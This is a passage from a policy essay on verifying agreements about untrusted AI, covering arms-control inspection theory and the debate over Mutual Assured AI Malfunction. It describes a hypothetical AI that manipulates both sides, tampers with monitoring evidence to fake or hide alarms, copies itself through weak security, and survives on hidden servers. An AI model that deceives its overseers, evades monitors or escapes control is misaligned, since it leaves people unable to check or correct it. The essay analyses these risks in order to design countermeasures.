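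According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict between openness and security is worst when the banned item is small, resembles civilian equipment or sits beside other secrets. A data centre that runs an untrusted AI can have all three features. The same chips might be used to run a hospital's software and to plan air strikes, and an inspector who examined them closely might learn about a company's models or an army's communications. Inspecting a commercial site in a country with a free press would expose fewer secrets than inspecting a military one. To find out whether a command was following an AI's advice, inspectors would have to read its orders and ask how it decided on them, and few armies at war would agree to that.

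In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as in a "dead zone" for arms control, because monitoring it would intrude on both military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to recognise, for example by giving it separate hardware or a watermark that others can check. This might help detect AI built into weapons, but it would do little to reveal a general who consults an ordinary-looking commercial server.

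In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always make a deal if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, however tempting it is to cheat. But the model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, though it can miss a breach. If monitors sometimes accused honest states, a deal could still collapse even if it exposed no secrets.

### Evidence that the AI can alter

Unlike a battleship, an enlisted AI might try to mislead the people looking for it, and it could have access to many of the computers that produce the evidence. It would want to hide its work for one command while persuading the other that its rival had already accepted an offer.

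The AI's interference would make an alarm weaker evidence of cheating. If the AI hid so well that the test caught only 20 per cent of cheats, an alarm would mean about a 10 per cent chance of cheating. If it instead raised the rate of false alarms from 10 to 30 per cent, an alarm would mean about a 12 per cent chance. Officers who knew about the interference would pay less attention to alarms, making it safer for a rival to actually enlist the AI. Officers who did not know would still read each alarm as a 30 per cent chance of cheating, and might enlist the AI themselves.

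AI Frontiers warns that a state could use advanced AI to design disinformation that makes its own programme look less advanced than it is. Inspectors might also rely on AI, since supporters of AI deterrence recommend AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In Carl Shulman's scenario, those AIs would be untrustworthy too.

The commands could keep some of the evidence out of an AI's reach. Human inspectors could count machines and write the results on paper, and sealed, offline meters could record electricity use. A neutral observer could also occasionally hide a few harmless servers on each side's territory and count how many the monitors found, so that the commands could measure the detection rate instead of guessing it.

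### Deterrence by sabotage

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how a side should respond if it detects a breach. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered an answer for the great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that no state would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence and that each would threaten to sabotage the other's projects, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). An attacker might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually to missile strikes on data centres.

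*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites two precedents for sabotaging a rival's project: the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear program, and the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that the standoff would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and disrupt it.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, giving a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent.

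Critics object that MAIM has no clear line for when to attack a rival's AI project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear signal to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human help would be a suitable red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this would be far too late, and that a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They also argue that vague threats can deter, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on America's power grid would bring nuclear retaliation.

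MIRI also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with ordinary espionage, and that states will not rush to accept verification without pressure. This answer is reasonable for data centres visible to satellites but poor for a server in an office basement.

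Sabotage might only cause delays. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and that AI developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Researchers at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, and that a state determined to continue would have to divert resources from research to defence.

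The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger and think that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that frightened states might attack even without a doctrine, but a doctrine of attacking on uncertain evidence makes false alarms more dangerous.

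The arrangement also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Delaney lists a limit on cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour. Weak security is a serious drawback if the AI is untrusted, because the AI could use the same weaknesses to copy itself to outside computers.

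Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make their own societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also hope to deter conflict through resilience. For the two commands, resilience would mean improving the telephone network and the spare command posts, which would help whether or not an alarm was true.

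Sabotage works best against a large project in a known place. The AI that wrote to the commands already runs on servers that neither side has found, so the government could destroy the province's guarded building without destroying the AI. Bombing the building would deprive the AI of what it had bargained for, but if the government acted on alarms that were right only 30 per cent of the time, it would usually be bombing an honest side during a ceasefire. The government could start with reversible steps, such as suspending trade or prisoner exchanges until the province opens the site and disconnects the machines. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that rewards tend to work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. Trade that began before the alarm would therefore give the government something to withhold.

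### Checks between factions in one country

Parties to a civil war have fewer of these tools than states do, and one side usually has more than the other. The government may control the airspace and hold the national electricity records, though perhaps not for the territory it has lost. The province can buy commercial satellite images, but these are unlikely to reveal a small site. A neutral state or a UN mission could correct this imbalance by giving both sides the same images and meter readings.

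In a civil war, people on the two sides may share a language and have relatives across the line, which makes it easier for a witness to pass on a warning. But inspectors are also more threatening, because they might belong to the enemy side. Iraq feared that even foreign inspectors would help its domestic enemies.

Rival companies have an easier problem if they answer to a trustworthy state. Several proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require companies to report how they use their computers, or require firms that rent out computing power to identify their customers. A regulator could examine both companies' records without showing either's secrets to the other, and a court could punish a breach without anyone enlisting an AI in return. Political movements could use the same system only if the regulator were independent of them all, because a governing party that inspected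 the opposition's computers for a hidden AI could also read the opposition's election plans.
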